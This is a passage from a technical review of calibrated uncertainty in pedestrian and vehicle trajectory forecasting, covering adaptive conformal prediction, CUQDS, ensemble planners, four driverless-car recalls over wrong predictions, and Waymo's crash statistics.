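Calibration was worse on unseen scenes than on familiar ones in every row. On average, the predictor trained for calibration was less well calibrated on unseen scenes (0.152) than the ordinary predictor was on familiar scenes (0.109). Training for calibration still helped on average, and its advantage over ordinary training shrank only from 0.053 on familiar scenes to 0.044 on unseen ones. On ZARA, however, it made calibration worse on the unseen scene.

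With the usual training, displacement error rose only from 0.56 to 0.62 m on average, while calibration error rose by 80%. On ETH, displacement error fell from 1.14 to 0.93 m, probably because three other scenes provide more training data than part of one small scene. A team that checked only displacement error on ETH would have concluded that the predictor had improved.

These figures come from one predictor and four scenes, all of pedestrians. They also don't include the direction of the error, so we can't tell whether a robot using these forecasts would take more risks or just move more slowly. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues ran their planning tests only with predictors trained on the same scene, so the effect of the lost calibration on collisions is unknown.

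### Adjusting the regions as errors arrive

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the regions during use. Let $\delta$ be the permitted share of misses, for example 5%. The method keeps a working value $\delta_t$, which it uses in place of $\delta$ to size the next region, and updates it after each observation:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t).$$

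Here $e_t$ is 1 if the true position was outside its region and 0 if it was inside, and the learning rate $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method reacts. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.02$, a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.019, which enlarges the next region. A hit raises $\delta_t$ by 0.001, which shrinks the region slightly, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss. Three misses in a row bring $\delta_t$ from 0.05 to below zero, where the formula gives an infinitely large region. Dixit and colleagues cap the region at the furthest an obstacle could physically deviate.

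This update can enlarge the regions only after a miss, because $e_t$ is the only new information it uses. If a car turns from an empty road into a street full of schoolchildren, $\delta_t$ does not fall until someone leaves their region. After a long run of hits, the regions will already be small when the car arrives, and each further hit raises $\delta_t$ slightly. A large error can also widen the next region, because the method sets the region's size from a list of recent errors, but this too happens only after the error.

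The delay is longer for forecasts that reach further ahead. A car can check a three-second forecast only after three seconds, and at 13.5 m/s it travels about 40 m in that time. Dixit and colleagues therefore compare each new position with the forecasts made one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on, and keep a separate $\delta_t$ for each number of steps. Errors in short forecasts can then reveal a problem early, but the regions for later times remain too small until the errors in the longer forecasts can be measured.

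In return, the method gives a guarantee that holds even if people change their behaviour or react to the robot. Over $T$ steps, average coverage is at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{\delta_0+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the starting value of $\delta_t$. In the example above, the last term is $3.5/T$, so it falls to one percentage point after 350 steps. At 20 updates a second, that takes 17.5 seconds. With a learning rate of 0.001, it would take more than four minutes.

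This guarantee applies only to average coverage over time, so a car's forecasts could have perfect coverage for 19 minutes on an empty road, none for one minute at a busy junction, and still reach 95%. It is also limited to forecasts one step ahead. In Dixit and colleagues' tests, one step was 0.05 seconds, while the plans covered ten steps. To extend the guarantee from forecasts to the robot's safety, Dixit and colleagues must also assume that the planner finds a permissible plan at every step.

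That last assumption often failed when they simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee. They ran 1,000 throws for each setting and compared the adaptive regions with a Kalman filter and an earlier method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The table shows the results for a permitted failure rate of 2.5%, with distances presumably in metres.

| Source of the uncertainty | Planner found a plan | Avoided the frisbee when it had a plan | Average closest distance |
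|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.9 |
| Resampling | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.3 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that the adaptive drone avoided the frisbee without such a wide detour. But it both had a plan and avoided the frisbee in only 83% of throws, compared with 97% for the Kalman filter. They attribute the missing plans to regions that change size suddenly when the learning rate is too high, even though their method runs ten learning rates in parallel and favours those with the best recent coverage. A robot using this method therefore needs a fallback, such as a safe way to stop. The test also doesn't cover the case that motivated the method, a pedestrian who reacts, because a frisbee doesn't react to a drone.

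In the crowd-navigation tests described earlier, adaptive ellipses also fell short of their target coverage in an unfamiliar crowd, and another adaptive method's regions grew without limit. Adaptation reduces the loss of coverage, but these results do not show that it reliably restores the stated coverage when the robot needs it.

### CUQDS

Huang, He and Miao (2025), in *CUQDS*, apply a similar correction to forecasts of cars. They train an extra module alongside an existing predictor to estimate a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each forecast. The module is a Gaussian process, which bases its estimate on how similar the new situation is to the training data. The prediction interval is the forecast plus or minus $\hat q_t\sigma$, and the multiplier changes after every forecast:

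$$\hat q_t=\hat q_{t-1}+\eta(\bar E-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate, $\bar E$ the average miss rate so far, and $\eta$ the size of the adjustment. If more than 10% of true positions have been outside their intervals and $\alpha$ is 10%, the intervals widen.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Argoverse recordings from Miami and Pittsburgh, with a target coverage of 90%. They compared it with SPCI, an earlier method that learns to predict the width of each interval.

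| Predictor | Plus or minus one $\sigma$, uncorrected | SPCI | CUQDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| LaneGCN | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| LBA | 57% | 60% | 72% |
| LBF | 57% | 61% | 72% |

CUQDS had the best coverage with every predictor, but it still missed about two to three times as often as its 90% target allowed. A rule that keeps widening the intervals while misses are too frequent should eventually reach that target, so the adjustments were probably too small for the length of the test. The uncorrected column makes the gain look larger than it is, because its intervals extend only one standard deviation either side of the mean. For a Gaussian, such intervals should contain 68% of outcomes, not 90%, so they were only moderately overconfident.

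With LaneGCN, Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary conformal prediction, which fixes the multiplier in advance. Coverage was 40%, compared with 75% for CUQDS, and they take this as evidence that the correction has to adapt. But the uncorrected intervals had 50% coverage, so the fixed multiplier must have been less than one. This means that at least 90% of errors in the validation data were smaller than the predicted $\sigma$, compared with only about half in the test data.

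The validation errors were much smaller than the test errors, which is surprising for recordings from the same two cities. Huang and colleagues took the validation sequences from Argoverse's official training set and the test sequences from its official validation set. The validation sequences may have resembled the training data much more closely than the test sequences did, which would make the validation errors misleadingly small. A calculation error could also explain the difference. In either case, engineers should separate calibration data from training data by place and drive, as well as by sequence.

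Both CUQDS and adaptive conformal prediction require data on where each road user actually went. Those outcomes are hidden in the official Argoverse test set, so Huang and colleagues had to divide the data differently. A car on the road can observe the outcomes only for road users who stay in view until the end of the forecast. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van, the car cannot measure the forecast's error and learn from it, and the forecasts for such pedestrians may well be among the worst.

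### Ensembles for rare cases

An ensemble can make a car more cautious before anything has gone wrong, because its networks should disagree more in situations that were rare in training. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, use this in a planner that guards against the worst forecast of the ensemble:

1. Ten networks of the same design, each with different random starting values, learn from the same driving data.
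2. The planner generates ten candidate paths for the car.
3. It calculates the cost of each path under every network's forecast. The cost is infinite if the forecast implies a collision.
4. It gives each path the highest of its ten costs, and picks the path for which this is lowest.

The planner therefore treats each network's forecast as possible and doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Zhou and colleagues tested it in a simulated left turn through traffic that ignored the lights. The other cars had random starting points and intentions, so some situations were common and others rare.

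| Networks | Plans without a collision | Average planned speed | Planned speed in the most common situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.09% | 6.89 m/s | 6.38 m/s |
| 2 | 99.23% | 6.66 m/s | 6.35 m/s |
| 5 | 99.61% | 5.91 m/s | 6.33 m/s |
| 10 | 99.65% | 5.63 m/s | 6.27 m/s |

Using ten networks instead of one cut the share of plans that led to a collision from 1.91% to 0.35%, and adding just the second network achieved most of that reduction. The ensemble slowed the car mainly where data were scarce, as it should. Average speed fell by 18% overall, but by less than 2% in the tenth of situations with the most training data. The car's overall average speed was higher than its average in these common situations with one network, but lower with ten.

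In one example, another car finished a right turn and then unexpectedly turned left. A single network predicted only further right turns at different speeds, but the ensemble's forecasts spread out enough to include most of the true path.

The test does not show what would happen with entirely new behaviour. Zhou and colleagues recreated the situations in the training data, so even the rare ones had some training examples. Networks can also agree on a wrong forecast, as they did in Chugh and Dorn's motorway experiments. The best of the ten forecasts was only 24% more accurate than a single network's, and picking the best of ten inevitably brings some improvement.

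An ensemble and an adaptive correction could work together, since the ensemble responds to unfamiliar situations and the correction responds to errors the ensemble did not predict.

### Four recalls for wrong predictions

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States report safety defects in their software to NHTSA as recalls, even when they have already updated every car. Four such recalls involve wrong predictions.

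| Recall | What the software predicted | What happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023, 300 vehicles | A bus would keep moving forward | The bus slowed, and the car hit it from behind | New software after 2 days |
| Waymo, February 2024, 444 vehicles | The wrong path for a pickup on tow | Two cars hit the same pickup | New software from 9 days later |
| Zoox, March 2025, 258 vehicles | A collision that was not going to happen | Cars braked hard, and motorcycles hit them from behind | Temporary measures after a day, new software after 3 to 6 months |
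| Zoox, May 2025, 270 vehicles | A car leaving a driveway would continue into the road | The car stopped, and the robotaxi could not avoid a collision | New software after 8 to 9 days |

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link, pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both sections, but then the rear one blocked its view of the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software still treated the hidden front section as moving forward and predicted that it would pull the rear section along, so the car braked too late.

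The rear section was in full view and slowing down. The software seems to have relied more on how such a vehicle should move than on how this one was moving, as in the Tempe crash and Cruise's 2022 left-turn crash. If the bus was braking at 2 m/s², a constant-speed forecast would have been off by 1 m after one second and 4 m after two. Comparing short forecasts with the rear section's measured position might therefore have exposed the error in time. The faulty software had been in use since 12 January. Cruise released an update two days after the crash and determined that the problem would not recur, but it does not describe what it changed.

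On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that the tow truck was driving in the central turning lane, while the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching in that lane mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

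Waymo attributes the error to the unusual arrangement, in which the pickup stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the truck. It does not say which path its software predicted. Waymo describes such an encounter as exceptionally rare, but the second collision shows that one rare situation can cause several crashes. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so a situation that causes an error in one car will probably cause the same error in the next. A risk calculation that treats these errors as independent therefore underestimates the chance of several crashes together. An adaptive correction running separately in each car would not have helped the second car, because that car had not yet made the error itself.

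Zoox's March 2025 recall concerns needless braking in two situations, which Claims Journal (2025) summarises from Zoox's filing. In one, the traffic light has just turned green and a cyclist is in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In the other, a motorcycle or bicycle is approaching quickly from behind. Each situation led to a crash in April 2024, according to Zoox's chronology. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake hit a Zoox car that had braked for a cyclist. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between the lanes came up fast behind another Zoox car and moved across its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which caused the crash.

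Overly cautious predictions can also lead to injuries. NHTSA's investigation, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), found that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox told the agency that it considered neither problem a defect, because the crashes were minor and the situations unlikely, but it filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position". The updated software reached the test cars with safety drivers in July 2024. It had reached all the driverless cars by 7 November, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025). Zoox reported no further cases after April 2024, and NHTSA closed the investigation after reviewing data that showed the braking problem had been resolved.

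A planner may brake unnecessarily because the predictor is underconfident and makes the predicted region around a cyclist too large, or because it is overconfident and wrongly certain that the cyclist will enter the car's path. Shrinking the covariances would help in the first case and could make the second worse. Zoox's description fits either case.

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car, without injuring anyone. In its filing with NHTSA, Zoox describes a vehicle that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software could predict with too much confidence that the vehicle would continue into the lane, and plan a path that left no time to respond when it stopped.

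Zoox concluded from simulations that this would happen only above 40 mph. By the stopping formula, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² needs 36 m to stop from 40 mph and 16 m from 25 mph, so at the lower speed it has more room to respond when a new observation contradicts the forecast. Zoox paused all driverless operations and resumed them two days later on slower roads. It sent the updated software to every car on 16 and 17 April.

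A forecast that gave substantial probability to both stopping and continuing would have let the planner choose a first move that suited either outcome. Enlarging the covariance around a vehicle predicted to cross the lane would have been a poor substitute.

### What the filings leave out

The companies wrote all four recall reports and chose how to describe the faults. For the fix, they generally mention only a software update. None of the reports gives the probability the software assigned to its forecast. Zoox's phrase "inaccurately confident" implies that the software had some measure of confidence, but it could describe a probability of 70% or 99.9%.

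Even an exact figure for a single forecast would not show whether the predictor was calibrated. An outsider would also have to know how often similar cars stopped when the predictor made the same forecast about them. Recalls mostly follow crashes, so they leave out the correct forecasts and the wrong ones that did no harm.

Operators could use their own logs to check whether the estimates hold up on public roads. A car in traffic makes thousands of forecasts an hour and can record the outcome of many of them a few seconds later, so checking a 95% region takes far less driving than measuring a crash rate. No operator appears to have published such a check for the software in its driverless cars. Uber's researchers reported coverage for their 2018 predictor, but only on recorded data.

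Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers a more recent recall, describes the fix in more detail. It states that the company's software could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", such as moving into a lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there. This describes the car's own manoeuvres, so the fault may not have been in the predictor. Every car had a safety driver. Avride restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software detected a potential conflict. Such rules can prevent a crash even when the software's confidence is wrong, but they do not correct that confidence.

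### Waymo's crash record

Crash rates measure the performance of a whole fleet rather than the individual failures described in the recalls. In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions that the results depend on the method.

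The two published figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. With that many crashes, chance alone could change the reduction by only a few percentage points. The estimate for human drivers adds more uncertainty, because it depends on which roads and crashes Waymo counts as comparable. Even if that estimate were twice too high, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

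An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, also supports this. It examined about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but only a very large error in the comparison would remove a threefold difference.

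This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but only weak evidence about whether their forecasts are well calibrated. The cars also have sensors that cover every direction and no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone. Their crash rate could be low even if the forecasts were underconfident, or if they were overconfident and other parts of the system usually compensated, for example because the planner leaves wide margins.

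To isolate the effect of calibration, Waymo would have to compare two versions of its software that differ only in their uncertainty estimates. Injury crashes are so rare, at about 0.7 per million miles, that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take more than a billion miles with each version. Hard braking and near misses are much more frequent, so Waymo could detect a difference in those sooner. It could also run both versions through the same recorded situations in a simulator first.
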